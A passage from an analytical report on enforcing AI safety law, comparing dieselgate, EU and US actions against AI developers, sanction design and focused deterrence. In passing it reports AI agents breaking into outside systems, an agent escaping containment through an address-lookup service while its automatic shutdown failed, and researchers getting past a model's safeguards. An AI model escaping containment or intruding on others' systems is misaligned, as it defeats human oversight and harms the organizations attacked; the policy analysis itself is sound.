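Still, the European authorities had not used all their powers. The Commission's own scientists had measured high emissions on the road by 2011. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that national authorities could have looked for defeat devices but had failed to.

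The European and American rules define a defeat device in very similar terms, which counts against a third explanation, that the European rule was more loosely worded. Crown Office Chambers (2026), whose barristers represented Renault, quote the European definition, which covers any part of a car's design that senses temperature, speed or another condition "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls work, and so makes them less effective. Both definitions apply to conditions that a driver would expect in normal use, and both make an exception for protecting the engine.

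Courts have nevertheless read the European text in opposite ways. In GSMB Invest, a 2022 case about cars whose emission controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, the EU's Court of Justice treated the software as a defeat device. Cockerill, interpreting the same text, declined to follow that ruling. Clifford Chance reports that she thought the ruling rested on flawed reasoning and on a factual mistake by the court that had referred the case.

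The law was therefore ambiguous, but this mattered mainly for software that responded to the weather. Volkswagen's test-recognition software was illegal on any reading, and European regulators had not caught that either. The difference in legal powers probably explains most of the gap in penalties. The industry's importance better explains why European officials didn't look for cheating, and perhaps why legislators had given them so little power to punish it.

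### AI investigations in December 2026

With AI the positions are reversed, because most frontier developers are American and the EU has the strongest law. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* points out that the AI Act will mostly police foreign companies. That should make the Commission more willing to act than Washington, although it also has to consider those companies' European customers.

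Reports differ on when the Commission first used its new powers because it sent more than one set of questions. The first set went out on August 24, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published the same week, quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirming that the Commission had just used the powers for the first time. The questions went to several leading developers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

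In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents that had broken into other organizations' computers. dpa-AFX's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported the requests by October 9. Constantin reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

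Some news reports called this an investigation. It was one in the everyday sense, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, which would themselves be only a step toward a fine. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

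A request still has some force, because a developer that lied about a break-in could face a fine even if the break-in turned out to be legal.

American authorities have mostly used older laws. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI in January 2026, after its chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent. That inquiry concerns laws on sexual images and unfair business practices, not SB 53.

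In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, under its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. An agency can thus be willing to investigate an industry that its government depends on.

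Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

| Enforcer | Company | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
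| European Commission | Several leading developers | Security, safety and copyright | Requests for information |
| European Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic | Agents that broke into outside systems | Requests for information; formal cases reportedly in preparation |
| California attorney general | xAI | Sexual images made by Grok | Investigation |
| FTC | OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible consumer protection violations | Investigation, with subpoenas |
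| Florida and eight other states | OpenAI | Claims that ChatGPT was safe | Lawsuits |

These steps amount to five sets of questions or accusations, and none is a finding that a company broke the law. Managers who want to estimate the chance of punishment still don't know how any of them will end.

Consumer protection law has an advantage when developers share a violation of safety rules, because a state doesn't have to prove that a model exceeded some threshold of catastrophic risk. It can compare what the company told its customers with what its employees knew. The disadvantage, as with SB 53, is that a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, and the law may not cover a dangerous model that is advertised honestly.

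### Bartz v. Anthropic and private suits

Authors got a much larger sum from an AI developer without waiting for a regulator. Three of them, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in 2024 over the books it had used to train its Claude models. The next year, a judge ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026.

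The size of the settlement depends on statutory damages under American copyright law. These let a court award a sum within a fixed range for each illegally copied work, without the owner having to prove any loss. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) counts 482,460 works and gives a range of $200 to $150,000 for each, so the possible total runs from about $96 million to $72 billion.

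| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for an innocent infringer | $96 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement before costs and fees | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the theoretical maximum. It had good reason to settle, because even a 3% chance of the maximum would have cost it $2.2 billion on average. The authors also had reason to settle, because they might have lost at trial and an appeals court was considering whether so many owners could sue together.

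Under SB 53, California could match the settlement only by proving 1,500 violations and winning the maximum fine for each. Copyright violations are easy to count because every book on a list is a separate work, but a prosecutor has no such list of skipped safety tests.

The authors didn't have to consider whether the payment would slow American AI research or help Chinese rivals. Their lawyers represented copyright owners, and the judge had to decide whether the settlement was fair, reasonable and adequate for those owners. Two technology trade associations had told the appeals court that letting the case proceed as a class action endangered the AI industry, but the case settled before that court ruled. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge heard arguments that the settlement was too small.

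This indifference makes a private suit a credible threat, but it can also do harm. A $72 billion judgment could have destroyed Anthropic and the jobs and services it provides, which a regulator would have had to consider. Plaintiffs' only reason to hold back is that a bankrupt company would pay them less.

Private lawyers also add enforcement capacity. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts the lawyers' fee at about $101.5 million for 34,382 hours, the equivalent of about 17 lawyers working full time for a year, at no cost to the taxpayer. The lawyers can then use what they learned against the next company. Copyright owners have accused other developers of using the same pirate libraries, and the settlement's price of about $3,000 per book gives both sides a starting point for negotiations.

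The settlement also left Anthropic itself open to further claims. It covers what the company did with the listed books before August 25, 2025, but not what its models wrote or anything it did later. Authors Alliance notes that some owners outside the group have already filed separate suits.

Private suits would be much harder to bring under most AI safety rules. The state AI laws leave fines to the attorneys general, and a skipped test may endanger millions without injuring any of them, so nobody has a loss to claim. The English diesel owners have already faced this problem. Cockerill accepted that they could sue over a defeat device, but in November Mercedes argued that it owed its customers nothing because they had lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

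Losing is also expensive in England, where the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal bill. Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win* reports that the car owners warned their insurance might not cover the costs the carmakers sought. After such a loss, investors may be less willing to fund the next case against a whole industry.

### The costs of relying on several enforcers

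Having more enforcers does not give each of them enough staff. The unit in the AI Office that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in summer 2026. Five members of the European Parliament had warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks, and The Next Web reported that it had struggled to get access to some models. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU was adding 38 people to the office. Two formal cases that each needed as much work as the authors' lawyers put into Bartz would occupy about 34 people for a year.

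Companies can also dispute whether an enforcer has any authority over them. OpenAI and Anthropic could rely on the AI Act's research exemption, but Stanciuc reports that the Commission might get around it by treating the break-ins as evidence that the companies had assessed their risks badly. That argument is untested, and a court could take years to decide it. American states face a challenge from the federal government, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court.

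A foreign enforcer may have much more to fear from an industry's home government than from its workers. McNeil notes that Trump was already angry about large EU fines on American technology companies. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European firms in response to EU technology rules, and named Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, among the possible targets. The threat was well aimed, because fines on American companies would then hurt the EU's own AI industry. European officials might delay a justified penalty, or reduce it until Washington no longer objects.

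Several enforcers can also give a company conflicting orders. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, while European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased. In the diesel cases, the same temperature software could be lawful in London and unlawful in Vienna. A global developer can sometimes follow the strictest rule everywhere, but that doesn't work when one rule requires it to keep a chat and another requires it to delete the same chat.

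Uncoordinated enforcers may even undo one another's penalties. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over its diesel cars. While still appealing that fine, Volkswagen accepted a €1 billion penalty from Germany in 2018, then argued that Italy was punishing it twice for the same conduct. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the ban on double punishment could protect Volkswagen even though Italy had fined it first, unless the two authorities had coordinated their cases closely enough. An AI developer facing several enforcers could likewise settle quickly with one and use that settlement to challenge the others' penalties.

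## Choosing a sanction that can be carried out

An enforcer with clear authority over a developer may still threaten a penalty that it would never impose. For example, it may be unwilling to shut a company down because that would badly hurt the company's customers. A warning letter wouldn't hurt the customers, but it wouldn't hurt the company either. The most useful sanctions hurt the offender a lot and everyone else very little, because the enforcer then has few reasons not to use them.

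### Eight sanctions, from mild to severe

| Sanction | Cost to the offender | Cost to others | How readily an enforcer would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding of a breach | Reputation, and evidence for private suits | Almost none | Very readily, once it has proof |
| Order to correct the breach | The cost of complying, which it owed anyway | Almost none | Readily |
| Daily fine until it complies | Grows with every day of delay | Little | Readily, if the law allows one |
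| Fine tied to turnover | Up to billions of dollars | Little, unless the company is short of cash | With some hesitation, since it may mean years in court |
| Outside monitor | Fees, staff time and some loss of secrecy | Little | Mostly as part of a settlement |
| Penalties on executives | Their savings, careers or liberty | Almost none | Rarely, because personal responsibility is hard to prove |
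| Suspension of one model | Lost sales, and customers who never return | Interrupted services and the cost of switching | Rarely, and mostly when the model itself is dangerous |
| Suspension of the company | Possibly its survival | Severe | Almost never |

Harm to others stays low until the last two rows of the table, so an enforcer can impose quite severe sanctions without harming customers much.

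Some of these sanctions deter less when every developer has broken the rule. A public finding normally leads customers to switch to a rival that followed the rule, but here there isn't one. An order to correct the breach doesn't punish anyone, so a developer that expects nothing worse can break the rule until the order arrives.

A monitor is more useful for finding breaches than for punishing them. HSBC's monitor could report that the bank was still falling short years into its agreement, but could not make it improve. At an AI developer, a monitor could check whether staff were shortening safety tests, which outsiders can't see. It would be hard to find five teams at once that understood frontier models and didn't depend on a frontier developer for work.

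Penalties on executives are attractive because customers hardly notice them. They also reach the manager who cuts a test short to keep his job and may not care much about a fine his employer pays. But the European and state AI laws fine companies, not managers. If legislators changed that, they would also need to protect the company's records, because frightened employees might stop writing down their doubts.

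### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arranged sanctions like these in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the bottom, followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of a license and, at the top, its permanent loss. Wider layers represent sanctions the regulator uses more often.

The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to a harsher measure only when a company refuses to cooperate, and returns to milder ones when the company complies. Persuasion takes few resources, and a company that meant to obey may become hostile if the regulator treats it as a criminal. Most cases should end with mild measures because every company can see the harsher ones it would face if it refused to cooperate.

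An enforcement pyramid fails if it has no sanctions between the mildest and the most severe. Suppose a regulator can only send warning letters or suspend a model. A developer's breach will do another $300 million in harm if it continues, but a suspension would cost customers $500 million. The regulator won't suspend the model, and the developer knows this, so it ignores the letter.

If the regulator could also fine the developer $10 million a day, it would do so, because the fine moves money from the developer to the state and costs customers almost nothing. A developer that holds out for two months pays $600 million, and its customers have that time to prepare for a suspension. If their preparations would cut the cost of a suspension to $200 million, and continuing the breach would still do $300 million in harm, the regulator would then do better to suspend the model. The fine therefore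 makes the threat of suspension believable. The regulator could also show a court that the developer had refused to obey a milder order.

California could accidentally create this kind of gap if it kept SB 53's small fines and added only the proposed power to order an emergency shutdown. The EU has more steps. The Commission can ask for information, request a correction, impose a fine or restrict a model's access to the market.

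The pyramid is also slow. If each step takes three months, a developer that resists will reach the fourth step after nine months, by which time it may have replaced the model in question. And a developer that skipped a test to release a model early has already benefited, so persuading it to run the test now still leaves it ahead. An enforcer should probably begin with persuasion when a breach is continuing and the developer seems confused, and go straight to a fine when the developer has already profited.

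Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for whole industries, in which the state first lets an industry regulate itself and threatens stricter rules if that fails. This suits a violation shared by every developer because the state doesn't have to pursue each company. But stricter rules would apply equally to a developer that behaved well, so the threat gives no single developer much reason to comply.

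### How large a fine would have to be

A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

Suppose a new model would earn $800 million in its first month, and half of that would be profit. Releasing it a month early would then be worth $400 million. The true gain could be several times larger for a model that takes customers from rivals, or close to zero for a minor update.

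A $1 million fine is 0.25% of this gain. A $1.5 billion fine is almost four times the gain, so it deters a developer that sees more than a 27% chance of paying it. But the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate and may impose much less than the maximum. A developer that expects to pay a tenth of the maximum, or $150 million, will release early even if it is certain to be fined.

In US states, the result depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose the developer skipped 12 tests it had promised to run and started selling the model 30 days too early.

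| What counts as a violation | Number | California maximum ($ million) | New York maximum ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early release as a whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each skipped test | 12 | 12 | 34 |
| Each day on sale | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Each skipped test on each day | 360 | 360 | 1,078 |

The New York column is based on the assumption that the $3 million maximum applies to every violation after the first, even within one case. A court might instead apply it only to a company that breaks the law again after losing a case.

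Only one of the eight totals exceeds the $400 million gain, and it relies on the most aggressive way of counting violations. A judge may well refuse to treat one manager's decision as 360 violations, and the developer will hear this from its lawyers. Legislators could remove the doubt by specifying in the statute what to count, as American law does for cars with defeat devices and for copied books.

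Daily fines also have to be compared with what the developer gains. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, the Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. The AI Act's penalty clause for general-purpose models has no daily fine. If it had the same one, our developer would pay up to $6.8 million a day while gaining about $13 million a day from the early release, so it would keep selling the model.

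### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government has stopped a leading developer's product once, and it did not accuse the company of breaking a safety rule. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended on Friday, June 12, with a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreigner anywhere in the world, including foreign employees in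 Anthropic's offices.

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Business customers had to find out which of their tools relied on the two models, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to consider disabling or rerouting those tools.

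Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic added a new filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

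#### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department relied on a power to control new technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power.

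The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. A developer can lose weeks of sales before a court decides whether the controls were lawful.

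#### Whether it was retaliation

Rasser recounts that earlier in the year Anthropic had tried to restrict how its models were used, and the Pentagon had then declared the company a supply chain risk. A senior Pentagon official had called its chief executive "a liar". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that nobody knew why the government had singled out Anthropic, so some people suspected that the company was being targeted.

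Anthropic's tests support that suspicion. Every model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and one of Anthropic's own cheapest models, could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

The motive remains unproven, and some evidence points the other way. The warning came from Amazon's researchers, not from the Pentagon. On June 26, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking in general.

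For deterrence, the more important problem is that no developer could tell what it should do to avoid such an order. A sanction discourages a breach only if breaking the rule makes the sanction more likely. The condition for compliance becomes

*g* < (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *F*

where *p*₁ is the chance of punishment for a company that breaks the rule and *p*₀ the chance for one that obeys it. Suppose a suspension costs a developer $600 million. If the chance is 20% for violators and zero for everyone else, the threat deters any breach worth less than $120 million. If obedient developers face a 15% chance, it deters only those worth less than $30 million.

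#### What a milder remedy might have done

Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale by adding a filter. The government could have kept the model on sale and ordered Anthropic to add the filter within a few days, or to disable only hacking-related tasks. Officials could not have been sure on June 12 that the problem was minor, so a short halt might have been reasonable. But they had no procedure for testing Amazon's claim quickly and no published standard for ending the halt.

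Rasser proposes a new agency to review the security of AI models. It would have emergency powers written for that purpose and be protected from pressure by companies and politicians. Just Security similarly argues that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, private one-off orders may be the Commerce Department's only tool.

The episode makes it more believable that Washington would suspend one model, but it is much weaker evidence that it would suspend several. The two models were three days old, so few customers could have built much on them, and both Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models were still available. Even a government that can tolerate 18 days without Fable 5 might be unwilling to suspend every frontier model for a day.

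### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Three months later, OpenAI stopped its own most advanced work. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company then examined each research task before letting it restart, and that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays".

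The new controls failed on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to be offline found that it could still use the service that looks up internet addresses. It used that service to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours.

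OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools until it had closed the gap and attacked its own system again to check the fix. It decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that work resumed on October 1, after 11 days, with the internet blocked.

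| | Export-control order | OpenAI's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Commerce Department | OpenAI |
| What stopped | Use of two released models | Training and testing of the most capable models |
| What customers could still use | Anthropic's older models | OpenAI's products already on sale |
| Length | 18 days | 11 days |
| Condition for ending it | None announced at the start | A proven fix and further security tests |

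OpenAI's pause shows that a developer can halt its most valuable research for a week or two without disrupting its customers. An enforcer could order a similar pause after a breach in training or testing and, as OpenAI did, state in advance what would end it. The enforcer would also need access to the company's computing records, because outsiders can't easily see whether training has stopped. OpenAI wrote its own conditions and decided when it had met them, and an enforcer shouldn't allow that.

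A compulsory pause would still hurt the company. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage because its rivals kept working. That disadvantage would help the sanction deter violations. If an enforcer paused all five developers, they would lose less ground to each other but more to developers abroad.

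Washington seems unlikely to order that. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes President Trump saying in the same week that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China. California or the EU could be more willing, but neither has shown that it is.

### Penalties that spare customers and workers

#### Fines paid in shares

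To escape the deterrence trap, in which a company can't afford a fine large enough to deter it, Coffee proposed that the company pay in newly issued shares, which would go to a fund for victims of crime. For example, a young developer with $5 billion in cash and a market value of $200 billion couldn't pay a $10 billion fine in cash, but it could issue enough new shares to give the fund 5% of the company, worth about $10 billion. It would still have the cash to pay its staff and serve its customers, while its existing owners' stake would fall from 100% to 95%.

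Coffee also thought this would get managers' attention, because their own shares and options would lose value and a large block of shares in outside hands would make a hostile takeover easier.

The main objection is that the state may own part of a company it is supposed to police. If the state's fund held 5% of the company, a later penalty that cut the company's value by $20 billion would cost the fund $1 billion. Lower Saxony's stake in Volkswagen gave it a similar reason to be lenient. The fund could avoid this conflict by selling its shares at once, but they are hard to sell when the developer isn't listed on a stock exchange and nobody agrees on what it is worth.

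#### Suspended fines

An enforcer can also impose a large fine and collect only part of it unless the company offends again. The developer in our example might pay $500 million now and owe another $1 billion if it broke the same rule within three years. To collect the $1 billion, the enforcer would only need to prove the new breach, since it would already have proved the original one.

The enforcer may be unwilling to collect when the time comes. UBS broke the condition attached to its 2013 waiver and received another waiver anyway. It would help if the developer had to deposit the $1 billion with a court at the start and an independent auditor decided whether it had offended again. The part due immediately also has to exceed what the developer gained from the breach. If it paid only $300 million for a breach that earned it $400 million, its first violation would be profitable, and all five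 developers could afford to commit one.

#### Limits on new releases only

An enforcer could let a developer keep selling its existing models but forbid it to release another until it complied. The EPA put this kind of pressure on Volkswagen when it refused to approve the 2016 diesels. Customers could still use the models they already have, but the developer in our example would lose about $400 million in the first month. The sanction also fits the offense, because if a developer saved a month by skipping a test, the enforcer can delay its next release by at least that long.

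But a ban on new releases does nothing about a dangerous model that is already on sale. It also doesn't stop the developer from training a stronger model and using it privately. This matters because the agents that broke into outside systems came from internal tests, not products. For breaches of that kind, the enforcer would also need to order a pause in training. A long ban could also keep customers on an old model when the new one is safer.

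#### Plans for essential users

Finally, the law could require each developer to plan for its own suspension. The plan would list the hospitals, power companies and other customers that couldn't safely lose a model overnight, along with the substitute each would use. Since the 2008 financial crisis, American law has required the largest banks to write plans for their own failure. The Commerce Department improvised a version of this for AI in June, when it let certain operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again before anyone else.

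It is hard to decide which customers are essential enough to exempt from a suspension. Every large customer has a reason to claim that it is essential, and the developer has a reason to agree. If the exempt customers provide half of the developer's revenue, a suspension costs the developer about half as much, and any danger from the model continues wherever those customers use it. A developer might offer hospitals a very low price to make its model harder to suspend.

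## Deciding which company to charge first

An agency with a usable sanction may still lack the staff to impose it on every violator. In the example with five developers and two cases a year, each developer had only a 40% chance of paying the fine once all five had broken the rule, because the agency picked its targets at random. If the agency instead announces whom it will charge first, it may not have to charge anyone.

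### Announcing an order

In *When Brute Force Fails*, a book on American crime policy, Kleiman (2009) called this approach dynamic concentration. He proposed that the police put enough officers into one district, or onto one group of offenders, to make punishment nearly certain, rather than spread them over a whole city. Once offending falls, fewer officers can keep it low, and the others can move to the next district.

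Suppose the agency ranks the five developers from A to E and promises to charge the first two violators on the list. Breaking the rule still earns a developer $100 million, and the fine is still $220 million. A would certainly be fined if it broke the rule, whatever the others did, so it complies. B is then first in line, so it complies too. C can work this out and knows it would be the first violator on the list, so it also complies. D and E reason the same way, and the agency never brings a case.

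The ranking would work even if the agency could finish only one case a year. If the agency instead chose at random among five violators, each would have a 20% chance of paying a penalty that year.

The same solution works in the two-person example on The Volokh Conspiracy, where the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, and both Al and Bob comply. *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) supports the idea with game theory and computer simulations. Kleiman and Kilmer found that concentrating sanctions can end a high rate of violation with less punishment than applying them at random, especially if a warning comes first. They also thought the result might apply to regulation.

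A ranking guarantees only that the agency will pursue the first company. In an earlier example, the regulator discovered 80% of breaches and won half its cases. With those odds, A would have a 40% chance of paying and an expected penalty of $88 million, so it would break the rule even if it were first on the list. For the ranking to deter A, the agency would have to win more than about 57% of its cases or raise the fine above $250 million.

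The developers at the bottom of the list also have to believe that those above them will comply. Suppose E, the last company, thinks each of the other four has an independent 20% chance of breaking the rule. E would then have an 82% chance of paying the penalty if it broke the rule, so it complies. If it put each rival's chance above about 41%, it would break the rule. With random selection that threshold was 88%, so a ranking can make the last company more likely to break the rule if the first ones seem likely to defy the agency. This is less of a problem when the duty is to publish a document, because E can see whether A and B have done it.

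Speed matters because a slow case ties up the staff needed to threaten the next company. If A appeals for three years, D and E may release several models before the agency gets to them. Kleiman thought severe penalties added to the delay, since officials hesitate to impose them and courts require more procedure before allowing them. In a first case, a fine comfortably larger than what the company gained by breaking the rule may work better than the largest fine the law permits.

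Finally, the companies have to hear the threat and believe it. Police projects that use this method usually warn likely offenders in person, and *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of such projects, treats this direct communication as a key element. An AI regulator could send a letter to each of the five companies. But Kleiman warned that a bluff makes later warnings less effective, and if A defied the warning and the agency did not act, the other four would know within days.

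### What trials on probationers found

The best-known test of swift and certain punishment began in Hawaii in 2004, when Judge Steven Alm changed how his court treated people on probation, who serve their sentences outside prison if they follow rules. Officers had usually let many violations pass, and a judge occasionally sent someone to prison for months or years. Under Alm's program, called HOPE, a judge warned each person at a hearing what would happen if they broke the rules. Officers tested people for drugs at random, and every failed test or missed appointment led to a prompt sanction, typically a few days in jail.

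*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports a randomized trial with 493 probationers in Honolulu. A computer assigned 330 to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation, and the researchers followed them for a year. The HOPE group did much better on every main measure, and its members were sentenced to an average of 138 days behind bars, compared with 267 for the others. Kleiman was evaluating an idea he had promoted, but court and probation officials witnessed the random assignment, and the outcomes came from official records.

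A larger trial with 1,504 people then tested the program in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018), the program did not reduce re-arrests, new convictions or probation revocations.

| Outcome | Hawaii: HOPE | Hawaii: ordinary | Four states: HOPE | Four states: ordinary |
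|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% | 30% | 44% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% | – | – |
| Re-arrested | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Lost their probation | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |
| Convicted again | – | – | 28% | 26% |

The Hawaii figures for missed appointments are the average share of appointments each person missed, while the four-state figures are the share of people who missed a visit, so only the gaps within each trial are comparable.

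The four sites generally ran the program as designed, so poor execution does not explain the difference in results. *Behavioral Science Critique of HOPE* (2016) describes a similar trial with 400 high-risk probationers in Delaware that also found little difference. The researchers in the four-state trial thought the results might depend on what ordinary probation was like. In Honolulu, people on ordinary probation failed nearly half their drug tests, so a stricter program had a lot of room to do better.

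Even in the four states, people in HOPE were more likely to keep their appointments and pay their fees. The certainty of punishment made them follow the rules that officers could easily check, but it did not make them less likely to commit crimes. An AI regulator could likewise get developers to publish every required document without getting them to test their models any more carefully.

Neither trial tested punishing offenders in a ranked order. Everyone in HOPE was liable to a prompt sanction from the first day. The trials are therefore evidence about whether people obey when punishment is quick and nearly certain, which is one part of concentrated enforcement, but not about whether charging one offender first makes the others comply.

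The approach tested in the HOPE probation program may also work differently on companies. Hawken and Kleiman expected HOPE to succeed partly because many offenders are impulsive and ignore distant threats. A developer employs lawyers to estimate such threats, so it should respond better than a drug user would to a likely fine two years away. But a judge can jail a probationer within days, while a company can delay a penalty by contesting the evidence and then appealing. The small number of developers is a reason to concentrate enforcement on one of them first, since the others would follow that case closely. On balance, the probation trials should not change our view of corporate enforcement much.

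### Wall Street's unrecorded messages

A closer comparison comes from American finance, where securities firms must keep records of their business communications. For years, bankers at many firms discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones, and their employers kept no copies.

Regulators started with JPMorgan, the largest American bank. In December 2021 its securities business admitted that the practice had been firm-wide from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and that managing directors responsible for enforcing the rules had taken part. The SEC imposed a $125 million penalty (*JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures*, 2021). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, ordered the bank to pay another $75 million (CFTC, 2021), for a total of $200 million.

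On the same day, the SEC said it had begun investigating other firms and gave an email address where they could report their own violations. It did not publish a ranking, but firms with the same problem now knew that the agency was looking for such violations and roughly how much they would have to pay.

Nine months later, 16 firms settled together. Eight groups, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, each agreed to pay $125 million, the same amount as JPMorgan (SEC, 2022). Two smaller firms paid $50 million each and a third paid $10 million. The CFTC imposed more than $710 million on the firms it regulated, bringing the day's total above $1.8 billion, according to Reed Smith's *SEC and CFTC Charge Several Firms with Recordkeeping Failures*.

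The agencies then worked through smaller firms. In a later round, 26 firms paid $393 million, according to Finance Magnates. The last 12 paid $63.1 million in January 2025, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC Fines 12 Firms $63.1 Million in New Off‑Channel Communications Settlements*. The SEC says it brought 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties. The CFTC had imposed more than $1.1 billion by September 2024, so the combined total was about $3.4 billion.

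The SEC's campaign is good evidence that one finished case can make a whole industry settle. The SEC didn't need 95 trials, because investigators could ask each firm to collect messages from a sample of its employees' phones, and firms had little to dispute once the messages were found. A skipped safety test would rarely leave evidence that is so easy to collect and so hard to dispute.

It is harder to tell whether bankers stopped sending unrecorded messages. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* reports that firms put more effort into keeping records, but that doesn't establish that bankers sent fewer unrecorded messages. The 2022 settlements aren't evidence of how firms responded to the JPMorgan case, because they covered conduct that ended before it.

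#### The dissenting commissioners

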